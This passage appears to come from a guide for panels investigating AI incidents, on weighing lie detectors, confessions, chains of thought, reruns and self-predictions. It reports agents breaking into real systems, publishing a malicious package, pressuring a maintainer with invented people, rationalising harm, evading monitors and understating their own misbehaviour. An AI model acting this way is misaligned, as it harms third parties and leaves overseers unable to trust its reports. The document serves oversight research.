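A contradicted claim may be a mistake, so a panel may want to know whether the model believed it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. Testing a lie detector therefore requires examples in which the model's belief is known. The researchers examined seven families of models that others had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. Such a model may simply have learned to give a false answer to a certain question.

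To get better examples, the researchers trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman. They first gave an ordinary model written instructions to hold the belief and deny it. They kept only the answers in which the chain of thought clearly showed the belief, then trained the model on those answers without the instructions.

They then tested some of the models in situations unlike those in training. In one, they asked for a French translation of a sentence in which the user describes going to the bakery. French grammar requires a different ending if the speaker is a woman, so the translation can reveal a belief that the model denies when asked. Models built on the newer of two Qwen models acted on the hidden belief in 78 per cent of such tests, and those built on the older one in 60 per cent. This is good evidence of a belief, though not proof that the model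 held it during every denial.

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest statements it clears. Guessing scores 50 per cent.

| Detector | How it works | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought judge | Another model reads the reasoning and the answer | 95 and 97 per cent on the two Qwen models | 82 per cent |
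| "Did you lie?" probe | Reads the model's internal states as it answers that question | 81 per cent | 65 per cent |
| Apollo probe | Reads the model's internal states during the original answer | 85 per cent | 52 per cent |
| Unrelated questions | Looks for a pattern in the answers to 50 other questions | 85 per cent | 50 per cent |

In tests on 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. These models lied because they were instructed to. The researchers did not repeat the comparison across sizes with models trained to lie, so the trend may not hold for a model that learned to lie in training. Two of the detectors were little better than guessing on such models.

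The judge's 82 per cent needs qualifying because the researchers had selected training examples that showed visible signs of the belief in the chain of thought, which the judge reads. The judge scored only 53 per cent on Llama 3.3 70B, an older model that writes no separate reasoning, even when the model was instructed to lie.

Even a detector that scores 82 per cent would mislead a panel when lies are rare. Suppose it catches 82 per cent of lies and clears 82 per cent of honest statements. If 100 of 1,000 statements are lies, it would flag 82 lies and 162 honest statements, so about two thirds of its accusations would be false. A panel could use it to decide which statements to check first, but should not report that a model lied just because a detector flagged the statement. In its own study of honesty and lie detection, Anthropic found that the simplest methods worked best: further training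 on general examples that discourage deception, and prompts that encourage honesty.

### What an admission is worth

An admission seems more convincing than a denial because people rarely incriminate themselves without reason, but models may do so more readily. Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and similar matters to an unmodified Llama 3.3 70B, and report that it falsely answered yes to four. For instance, it claimed to have a goal that it was not meant to disclose to users. It also answered yes when asked whether it had a "hidden objective" but no when asked about a "secret objective".

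The number of false admissions is uncertain because the researchers' text lists five but their table shows four. The table contains only 21 questions, and the missing one may account for the fifth admission. Six of the questions concern harmless aims, such as being helpful. Without those six, the rate would be four in 15, or perhaps five in 16 if the missing question is included.

They put the same questions to a version of Llama that did have a hidden objective, to exploit flaws in the models that score answers during training. On the eleven questions in the table about that objective, the trained version admitted it three times, while the unmodified model falsely claimed to have it four times. The numbers are too small to show that innocent models confess more often, but they are no evidence that a confession distinguished the guilty model from the innocent one. The trained version also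 falsely claimed a secret plan to take over the world.

Open questions can also produce false admissions. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) found that an unmodified Llama 70B, when pressed to name its goal, sometimes invented one, such as keeping users engaged or promoting its developer. Up to 9 per cent of its answers matched a hidden trait that the researchers were looking for in other models.

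A panel can calculate the effect of a confession from three numbers. Suppose it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and assumes that a model with one confesses 60 per cent of the time and a model without one 18 per cent of the time. The first two figures are invented, and the third is Llama's four in 22, used here for illustration.

Among 1,000 such models, 200 would have a hidden objective and 120 of those would confess. Of the 800 without one, 144 would also confess. The probability that a confessing model has a hidden objective is therefore

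120 / (120 + 144) = 45 per cent.

Among the models that deny having a hidden objective, 80 have one and 656 do not, so a denial lowers the probability to 80 / 736, or about 11 per cent. The confession more than doubles the panel's estimate, but it is still more likely than not that the model has no hidden objective.

The result depends heavily on how often innocent models confess. On different questions, about four specific hidden traits, Llama falsely confessed 17.5 to 20 per cent of the time, but two newer Qwen models did so at most 2.5 per cent of the time. The table keeps the other two assumptions and varies this rate.

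| Innocent models that confess | Probability after a confession | Probability after a denial |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 per cent | 86 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 18 per cent | 45 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 31 per cent (five in 16) | 32 per cent | 13 per cent |

A panel should therefore measure the false-confession rate of the model it is questioning, using wording as close as possible to the real interview's. The confession rate for guilty models is harder to measure, because that requires a similar model known to have the objective. If a model has learned to conceal its objective, a confession rate of 60 per cent is probably much too high, and both confessions and denials are then weaker evidence than the table indicates.

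Asking many questions makes a false confession more likely. If an innocent model had an independent 18 per cent chance of saying yes to each question, it would confess at least once in ten questions 86 per cent of the time. A report that quotes one yes and omits nine denials would be seriously misleading.

A confession is much stronger evidence when it leads the panel to something new. If only the model had mentioned a second deleted test and the version history confirms the deletion, it no longer matters how often the model confesses falsely. Logs don't record a hidden objective, so the panel can test an admission of one only through the model's behaviour.

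## Testing why it acted as it did

The version history proves that the invoicing agent deleted the test, but no log records why. A panel can look for the reason in the chain of thought the model wrote at the time, in its later explanation, and in reruns that change one feature of the situation. The chain of thought and the explanation are both the model's own words, so they can agree and still be wrong.

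A chain of thought is useful because the model wrote it before anyone was investigating. It can establish what the model had noticed and which options it had considered. If the invoicing agent wrote "accounts may still need this" and then deleted the test, the panel knows that the agent had noticed the risk. But a chain of thought can't establish that the stated reason led to the act. A later explanation is mainly useful for suggesting causes, which the panel can test by changing features of the situation, rerunning it and seeing what the model does. Reruns can establish that a feature makes an act more or less likely, but only if the panel thinks to change that feature.

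### Whether chains of thought give the real reasons

Researchers test whether a model accurately explains its answers by giving it a reason to choose a particular answer and checking whether its explanation mentions that reason. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples. In one version they reordered the options so that the correct answer to every example was (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified it with plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern.

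In 2025 Anthropic ran a similar experiment on reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. It had four steps.

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours one option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option, because the hint very probably caused the switch.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought mention the hint.

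Suppose 40 answers switch and 10 of the 40 chains of thought mention the hint. The model has then disclosed its reason 25 per cent of the time. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that Anthropic found similarly low rates for some hints in a study of models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

*Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the hint experiment on several families of reasoning models, and its results depended heavily on which grader was used. One automated grader found that the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of cases, and another found 82.6 per cent. For hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with someone, the graders differed by 43 percentage points. A panel that quotes a single figure for how honest a model's reasoning is should therefore also say how the researchers graded it.

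In the same experiment, models acknowledged social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. If the invoicing agent deleted the test because the engineer seemed to want a quick pass, that may be the reason it was least likely to write down. The models also seemed to leave more out of their final answers than out of their chains of thought, though this result is approximate because it comes from counting keywords. It is still a good reason to ask the developer for the raw chain of thought instead of a summary.

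Hint experiments may make chains of thought look less reliable than they are in long agent runs. A model can follow a hint without writing about it, but it usually has to work out the steps of an hours-long attack in writing. However, the newest models may be learning to keep more out of the text. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) states that the model is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. The model's system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

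When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid messages in innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide, and OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. Even so, a panel investigating Astra should give little weight to the absence of incriminating thoughts.

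Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. Astra uses a looped Transformer, a design that runs text through the same layers repeatedly, so more of the computation can happen before the model writes a word. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Panels would then depend on reruns for most of their evidence about motive.

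### Anthropic's four incidents

The fullest published attempt to establish an AI system's motives is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026). It covers the four incidents that METR is also investigating. In each, Anthropic had told a Claude model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and asked it to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. A misconfiguration had given the model internet access, and the instructions did not specify which systems were off limits.

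Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, so it tried to get a phone number to sign up for email and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. It eventually found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.

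Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the secret on its assigned target and then found a real company with almost the same name. The model downloaded user records and deleted an account. The same company was also attacked in three other runs of the exercise.

After 24 hours, the exercise shut down the machine that an internal research model was targeting. The model tested whether the internet it could reach was real, concluded that it was a sealed replica, and broke into a neighbouring system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

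An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. The command to do so failed, as did seven later attempts to give up. The model eventually broke into a stranger's machine, which it described as part of the exercise. Anthropic has not studied this incident as deeply as the others.

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed over the summer. In July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs the model during a test.) Anthropic wrote that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they met were simulated. It also expressed cautious optimism because its newest model had stopped when it realised that its target was real.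 By 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions.

The September assessment calls these faults biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. The misconfiguration still explains how the models reached the internet, but not why Mythos 5 continued after seeing so many signs that it was on the internet.

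Anthropic was investigating its own models, and AI graders did much of the classification, which its staff could not fully check. But the company had an interest in keeping the July explanation, so withdrawing part of it makes the later explanation more credible. Anthropic also published the Mythos 5 transcript, which lets outsiders check the most serious case.

### What the reruns found

Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that uploading the package would be "NOT okay" if this were the real internet. It then decided that the network was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the authorities that vouched for websites' identities, and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The network, the authorities and the date were all real.

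To see whether the model could recognise such evidence, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the results probably came from real systems. In the original chain of thought, the model clearly treated what it saw as real only three times, which Anthropic gives as 1 per cent. It described the evidence as part of the simulation 72 per cent of the time and ignored the question in the remaining 27 per cent. (Three cases would be only 0.2 per cent of the run's roughly 1,880 actions, so the percentages seem to cover only some of them.)

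The gap between 79 and 1 per cent probably exaggerates the bias. Anthropic asked the separate copies whether each result was real, but nobody had asked the original model. The original had also read that it had no internet access, which was a legitimate reason for doubt. The comparison for the internal research model is fairer, because it covers a period when the model was openly considering the question. The gap there is smaller but still large, with the model counting 31 per cent of the evidence as signs of a real system and a separate copy counting 66 per cent.

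Anthropic then restarted the models from points in their transcripts with the evidence altered.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the network was real | About 45 per cent of reruns went ahead with or without them |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating that the host was on the public internet | None used the original route to upload the package, but 22 per cent looked for a simulated one |
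| Internal research model | Made the real company look fictitious | The share that stopped fell from 5.5 per cent to zero |
| Internal research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real | All stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing an established business | The share that engaged with the company's system went from 69 to 67 per cent |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner forbidding access | The share fell to 23 per cent, nearly all of it reading only |
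| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note forbidding access | None engaged |

Opus 4.7's stated reason holds up fairly well in this test. In its chain of thought, the model acknowledged that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise. If that was its reason, evidence that the company was real should have little effect on its behaviour, while evidence that the attack was unauthorised should have a large effect. Anthropic found this pattern. The model was still reckless, because it almost never asked who had given permission.

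The evidence for Mythos 5's stated reason is much weaker. When Anthropic added signs that the network was real, just before the model committed to its plan, the share of reasoning chains in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. In one rerun it wrote that the registry looked real, or was "a very complete simulation", and that it was proceeding regardless.

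However, telling the model outright that the host was on the public internet did stop the uploads by the original route, so the simulation explanation was not just an excuse. The model seems to have needed this explanation to continue, but it kept to it despite almost any evidence that left room for doubt. Alternatively, the model may have taken the added line as an instruction to stop.

The later answers were less stable. When Anthropic interrupted Mythos 5 soon after it had chosen its plan, the model acknowledged possible harm to real systems in up to 88 per cent of answers. By about action 250 of the run, the share had fallen to 15 per cent. Telling the model that its reply was a private note raised the average from 13 to 27 per cent. When the model conceded some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model withdrew the concession in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or limited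 its actions in only 7 per cent.

Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal states into English. For 234 actions, the model described the environment as simulated in its chain of thought, but 44 of those actions had a translation suggesting that the environment was real. This may mean that the model had doubts it did not write down, but the translations can contain made-up content, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

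### Reading the acts before the reasons

The reasoning that justified the PyPI attack also misled one of Anthropic's safeguards, a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 that reads transcripts after a run and flags dangerous behaviour. In tests, the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the model's chain of thought, because it accepted the claim that everything was simulated. It flagged about 50 per cent when Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the instructions, tool calls and results.

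Reviewers should still read the reasoning. The same monitor would have caught the internal research model, but probably only because that model noticed the harm and wrote about it. At OpenAI, the chains of thought were Wijk and colleagues' main evidence that the agents wanted to understand the scorer.

A panel should therefore read what the system did and form a view before reading its reasons. To make this possible, someone prepares a copy of the transcript without the chain of thought or the model's messages to people. At least one reviewer reads this copy and writes down what the agent appeared to be trying to do, how serious its conduct was, and which explanations would fit. The reviewer then opens the full transcript and records whether the reasoning changed that view, and why. The same order is worth using with AI readers, because the reasoning can sway them too.

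Reviewers who read this way also notice what the agent did not do. A model that sincerely wondered whether its surroundings were real would probably check. The internal research model did, writing about 50,000 tokens as it ran tests, although it drew the wrong conclusion. Mythos 5 never tested the question systematically. In the invoicing case, an agent that thought the rounding test was outdated could have looked up when someone last changed it. If the tool calls show that the agent never opened the test's history, the panel has some reason to doubt its explanation before running any experiments.

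### Designing a rerun

A rerun should begin with one explanation and a prediction that could prove it wrong. To check whether the invoicing agent deleted the test because it looked outdated, the panel can add the note saying that the accounts department relies on the test and predict fewer deletions.

The panel keeps everything else the same, including the exact version of the model, its standing instructions and settings, its tools, the files, and the transcript up to the restart. As with interviews, it sets the scoring rules in advance and uses graders who do not know which version of the project each run used. Under those rules, for example, disabling the test without deleting it should probably count as the act.

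The comparison runs also need a note of similar length, but irrelevant to the question, because any added text can change what a model does. In the reruns of the internal research model, the rate of stopping rose from 5.5 to 14 per cent when Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a neutral sentence. A panel that compared the statement "this is real" only with the unedited transcript would wrongly attribute some of the effect of adding a sentence to what the statement says.

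The result also depends on where the panel restarts the transcript. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the task's limits into the Mythos 5 transcript near the model's harmful actions. The model stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder came immediately before the restart, but in only 40 per cent when three of the model's own turns came between the two. A model tends to continue what it has begun, so a panel that restarts too late may be measuring that tendency instead of the original motive. For the invoicing agent, the panel should restart after the second failed repair and again from the beginning of the task.

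Suppose the panel runs each version 100 times from the second failed repair. The agent deletes the test in 60 runs with the irrelevant note and in 35 with the note about accounts, a difference of 25 percentage points. The usual approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for a difference between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, with *n* runs each, is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*].

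The difference here is 0.25 ± 0.13, so the true difference is probably between 12 and 38 percentage points. The note clearly matters, which supports the agent's stated reason. But the agent still deleted the test in 35 runs after reading that people needed it, so that reason can't account for all the deletions.

With only 20 runs of each version and the same rates, the interval would run from −5 to 55 points, so the panel could not rule out that the note made no difference. The panel would need about 60 runs of each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop from 60 to 35 per cent, and about 385 for the same chance of detecting a drop from 60 to 50 per cent.

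The same arithmetic can be applied to other people's reruns. The percentages Anthropic published for Opus 4.7 are all consistent with 48 runs of each version. If that is the number of runs, the banner forbidding access reduced engagement by between 28 and 64 percentage points, a clear effect. The business record could have reduced it by as much as 21 points or increased it by as much as 17. The experiment is good evidence that authorisation affected the model's behaviour, but it can't rule out that the company being real also had an effect.

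More runs from one restart point help less than the formula implies, as do repeated answers to one interview question. A panel that can do 300 runs would usually learn more from 30 runs at each of ten restart points than from 300 runs at one.

### What a rerun cannot settle

A panel can't rerun a model that the developer has withdrawn. If Wijk and colleagues are right about the agents' motive for the Hugging Face attack, one added sentence telling them that the scorer checked only the secret string should have removed their reason to attack anyone. Nobody could test this on the model behind most of the attack because it has been deactivated, and a trial with GPT-5.6 Sol would provide only indirect evidence about that model.

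A rebuilt setting is never exact either. When Anthropic continued a rerun for several turns, another Claude model had to invent the tool results, since the company could not let Mythos 5 attack PyPI again. Anthropic also built a new simulated scenario with similar temptations, in which an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 31 per cent. Because this was a different scenario, designed to provoke such behaviour, the 82 per cent is not the chance that Mythos 5 would attack PyPI again. In every run with severe harm, the model had also written, correctly, that its surroundings, or at least the people in them, were fake.

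Results can also differ between incidents involving the same model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a July exercise by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which had deliberately left internet access on. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, and UK AISI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub and invented people to press its maintainer to accept it.

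Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed that run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. The institute found that Mythos 5 often continued even when told that its target was a real person with no part in the test. In the PyPI reruns, however, one plain statement that the host was real had stopped every upload by the original route. The settings and wording differed, so both results may be right, but a panel with only the PyPI reruns would have been too confident that telling the model the truth would stop it.

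Even a perfect rerun produces only a rate, from which no one can tell what caused one particular act. In the invoicing example, the note about accounts would prevent about 25 of every 60 deletions, assuming that it never causes one, so there is about a 42 per cent chance that it would have prevented the original deletion. The panel can report that the test's apparent age makes this model more likely to delete it, but not that this was why the model deleted it that day.

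The internal research model's decision to stop poses the same problem. If the 5.5 per cent chance of stopping within ten actions applied independently to each further ten, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43 per cent of the time. But if some runs were certain to continue from the start, the chances would not be independent, and the model might never have stopped in most runs. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

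A rerun also cannot explain how a model came to respond as it does, which requires evidence from training. Anthropic searched for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause. However, it had trained two versions of the model and released the one without certain exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Employees had found that version more usable. Anthropic later took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it a broader set of these exercises. Its median bias score was 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4 for the released model. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake.

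Anthropic also built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in settings that encourage cheating did so in 38 per cent of runs. This is good evidence that such training can make an attack of this kind more likely. The panel at OpenAI had no authority to examine training, so it could not investigate whether training had this effect there.

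## Judging what it would do next

People who commission a review usually also want to know whether the system would do the same again, or something worse. Behavioural tests can answer only part of this, because an agent in use meets far more situations than anyone can stage, and long tasks with tools are expensive to build and hard to measure. Asking the model what it would do takes one short question. If the invoicing agent could predict in which projects it would delete a failing test, a panel could learn in an afternoon what might otherwise take months of testing.

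Researchers can test a model's predictions about its own behavior by asking it how often it would do something, then comparing its answer with the measured rate.

### Comparing predictions with behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made this comparison for nine models from six developers. They ran three of the models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) both with and without reasoning, so they report twelve sets of results. They measured nine behaviors, including abandoning a correct answer when a user objects, lying under pressure, using a forbidden tool, breaking an airline's rules because a customer insists, and blackmail.

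The researchers divided each behaviour into conditions and measured how often the model showed the behaviour in each. In the test of giving way to users, for example, each condition was an academic subject, and they measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer in that subject after the user insisted on another. The model then had to predict these rates. In the simplest version, it said in how many of 100 such situations it would act that way.

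Blandfort and Pawar scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates. A correlation runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely two sets of figures rise and fall together. Its square is the share of the variation in one set that the other accounts for. With a correlation of 0.24, the predictions account for about 6 per cent of the variation in behaviour (0.24² = 0.058).

| Who or what made the prediction | Information available | Average correlation | Share of variation |
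|---|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | A description of the situation | +0.04 | 0.2 per cent |
| The model, about AI agents in general | A description of the situation | +0.16 | 3 per cent |
| The model, choosing in which of two situations it is likelier to act | Descriptions of both | +0.22 | 5 per cent |
| The model, about itself | Its own measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 | 4 per cent |
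| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | The same measured rates | +0.28 | 8 per cent |
| The model, about itself | The exact test questions | +0.24 | 6 per cent |
| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test questions | +0.28 | 8 per cent |
| Other models, each about itself | The exact test questions | +0.35 | 12 per cent |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | Nothing from the model itself | +0.53 | 28 per cent |

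(The correlations are averages over many models and behaviours, so their squares are only a rough guide.)

Given only a description, the models made almost worthless predictions about themselves. More information improved their predictions, but it helped outsiders just as much. Claude Sonnet 4 made better use of a model's past record than the model did. When the models saw the exact questions, their predictions were no less accurate if they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" than if they were asked about themselves, and other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior better than its own answers did. On average, a panel would predict GPT-5.5's behavior better by asking several other models how they would behave than by asking GPT-5.5 about itself.

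This suggests that the models can predict reasonably well how AI assistants behave in general, but can predict little about how they differ from one another. Their answers matched their own behaviour (+0.27) barely better than they matched other models' behaviour (+0.25). How much this matters depends on the behaviour. Models largely find the same academic subjects hard, so each has little distinctive behaviour to predict. They differ far more in when they break an airline's rules, and there neither the average behaviour of other models (−0.09) nor a model's prediction about itself from a description (+0.01) was any use as a guide.

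### Flattering predictions

A correlation does not show whether the predictions are too high or too low overall. If an agent deletes tests in 10, 20 and 30 per cent of projects of three different kinds and predicts 1, 2 and 3 per cent, the correlation is a perfect +1, although every prediction is a tenth of the actual rate. Blandfort and Pawar therefore measured this error separately.

For the six behaviours where a high rate is harmful, the models predicted rates for themselves that were on average 15 percentage points lower than those they predicted for AI agents in general. For accuracy, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves higher than agents in general. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the results, so it is exploratory, but they had predicted in advance that the models would understate their own rates, and the models did.

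The largest error concerned forbidden tools, which all twelve entries predicted they would essentially never use under pressure. Three never did, but the other nine did so in about 42 per cent of cases. The wording of the question also affected predictions. One Gemini model, asked in general terms about a graded exam, predicted that it would choose the option worth the most points 75 per cent of the time. When the question made clear that this meant giving a wrong answer for points, its prediction fell to zero. A panel that describes the misconduct clearly, as it normally should, may therefore get a less accurate answer.

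Larger models did not clearly do better. The three frontier models' predictions about themselves beat the smaller models' by only 0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement remains possible. Of the thirteen claims that Blandfort and Pawar had fixed in advance, nine held, one held in part and three failed. One of the failed claims was that the data could rule out even a small advantage for frontier models. In the long agent tasks, the models saw only the opening situation, so some of the failure may reflect the difficulty of forecasting a long interaction. A panel would face the same difficulty, because it would usually be asking about such tasks.

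### Why consistent answers can predict badly

The models' predictions were inaccurate but consistent. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated the questions, the two halves of the answers correlated at 0.8 to 0.95, so the models were not guessing at random.

A questionnaire study found the same gap between self-reports and behaviour when comparing models. Researchers had often given AI models personality tests written for people, but the results predicted behaviour poorly, possibly because traits such as extraversion don't describe how models differ. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) ruled out that explanation by writing 300 items about things AI models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, in a new conversation each time.

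The answers grouped into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Each model's scores were stable, correlating at 0.965 or more between runs. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies from the same models to ordinary requests. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the five traits, and three AI models rated all 2,500.

The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the human ratings at only .09 on average, which accounts for less than 1 per cent of the differences between models. The ratings were noisy, but human and AI raters agreed at .51, so the models did differ in ways that raters could detect. Guardedness is the most informative case because human raters measured it more reliably than any other trait, yet its correlation with the models' own scores was −.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model,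 but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

Verbosity had the strongest correlation, at .40, but with 25 models the confidence interval still included zero. The models' verbosity scores barely correlated with how many words they wrote (.12). When Contreras asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios instead of direct statements, the models' new ranking was unrelated to the original one. Some of the gap may therefore come from comparing a questionnaire with ordinary conversation, but an interview also differs from ordinary work.

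Both studies offer a similar explanation. A model learns from a great deal of text about AI assistants, and further training gives it a consistent way of describing itself as helpful and careful. Neither process rewards it for keeping track of what it does. A rate is also harder to report than a single answer, because a model working on one problem computes something about that problem, but never how often it would delete a test across a thousand projects.

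The models might also have been concealing their rates. Blandfort and Pawar tried a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects, in which respondents give the number of acts on a list that they would commit, but not which ones. Comparing answers for lists with and without the sensitive act gives its rate without requiring anyone to admit to it. On the six smaller models, the rates obtained this way had an average correlation of zero with behaviour. The models seem more likely to have lacked the information than to have hidden it, although the experiment cannot fully separate the two explanations.

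Contreras also found a risk for panels that use one AI model to check another's self-description. Models' own scores for responsiveness correlated at .53 with AI raters' scores but only .18 with people's. This difference comes from one test with 25 models, but if it is real, an AI checker might confirm a model's account mainly because both have the same idea of a good assistant.

### Evidence that models know something about themselves

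Other experiments have been more encouraging, especially when the behaviour comes from recent, specific training. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples that displayed a tendency without naming it. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the models could then describe tendencies such as their attitude to risk. Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first's. The first did better, which suggests it had some information the second lacked.

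Later work has disputed how far this goes. A comparison of 21 models found that their explicit judgments about language matched their internal probabilities no better than general similarity between models would predict. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the evidence for privileged access to a model's own states mixed. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour and found that this improved some narrow predictions. But the training also changed the behaviour, so each model was partly describing how it had behaved before the training.

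The strongest positive result concerns behaviour that a model does not normally report. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, worked with eight versions of one Qwen model. Seven had each learned a different hidden behaviour, such as switching to French after a certain code word or giving dangerous advice when a request mentioned the sea, and the eighth had none.

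Their method works in three steps.

1. Compare the model's internal states as it reads its special training data with its states as it reads ordinary text. The average difference should reflect what it learned.
2. Train a small add-on that keeps this pattern active while the model answers general questions about itself, such as whether anything is unusual about how it responds.
3. Add a second constraint that makes the model describe the behaviour in plain English, because it might otherwise simply start answering in French.

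The add-on produced correct reports for all seven behaviours. Averaged over the eight versions, at least one of five answers was right for 66 per cent of questions, compared with 39 per cent for an earlier method that trains a single add-on for many models. The earlier method was also unpredictable. It detected, on every question, a model that inserts French phrases, but never detected the one that switches entirely to French.

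There is fairly good evidence that these reports reflect what the model learned. When Kutsyk and Zieliński applied the method at several points in the French-switching model's training, it produced correct reports for at most 8 per cent of questions until the model had properly acquired the behaviour, then for more than half. A model that had trained only on absurd answers to trivia questions reported a general tendency to say untrue things. An AI grader classed 420 of 500 answers as general reports like this, but the count is much too high, because independent raters accepted only about 30 per cent of such classifications across the behaviours they checked.

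The main problem for an auditor is that 29 per cent of the new method's answers confidently described a distinctive behaviour other than the one the researchers had implanted. The researchers also counted a question as a success if any one of its five answers was right. If the answers were independent, a success rate of 66 per cent would require only about one in five to be correct. The researchers knew which answers were right, but an auditor would have to test all five. The method also requires the model's internal states and the relevant training data, which a panel whose mandate excludes training would not have.

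Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked narrower questions, such as whether a small change to a prompt would change the model's answer. They gave credit only for predicting better than a simple rule. For example, a model whose answers change in 5 per cent of cases can score 95 per cent by always predicting no change, which requires no self-knowledge.

The models showed some skill at predicting their own behaviour, but they made striking mistakes. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved an arithmetic problem whose answer was 623, and both predicted that a misleading statement would not change their answer. When the researchers inserted the statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. Claude Opus 4.7 put the chance that it would use certain standard functions in a program at 92 per cent, but it used one in only one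 of five attempts.

Further training on such questions improved three families of models. The improvement did not consistently depend on a model predicting its own behaviour, since a Qwen model could explain a Llama model's answers better than the Llama model could. In a small trial, Zeng and colleagues gave models' self-reports to people or systems trying to break the models' safeguards. The attackers got useful ideas from the reports, but the effect was small and depended on the setting.

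*AuditBench* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about laboratory successes. It provides 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours for testing auditors' methods, and some of these models confess readily. The researchers consider this unrealistic, because a more capable model with something to hide might not confess. They also found that an AI investigator could have relevant evidence and still fail to form a correct hypothesis from it. In all these experiments, the self-report was useful as a lead, but it became evidence only when someone tested it against behaviour or already knew the answer.

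### What an interview reveals about a person's decisions

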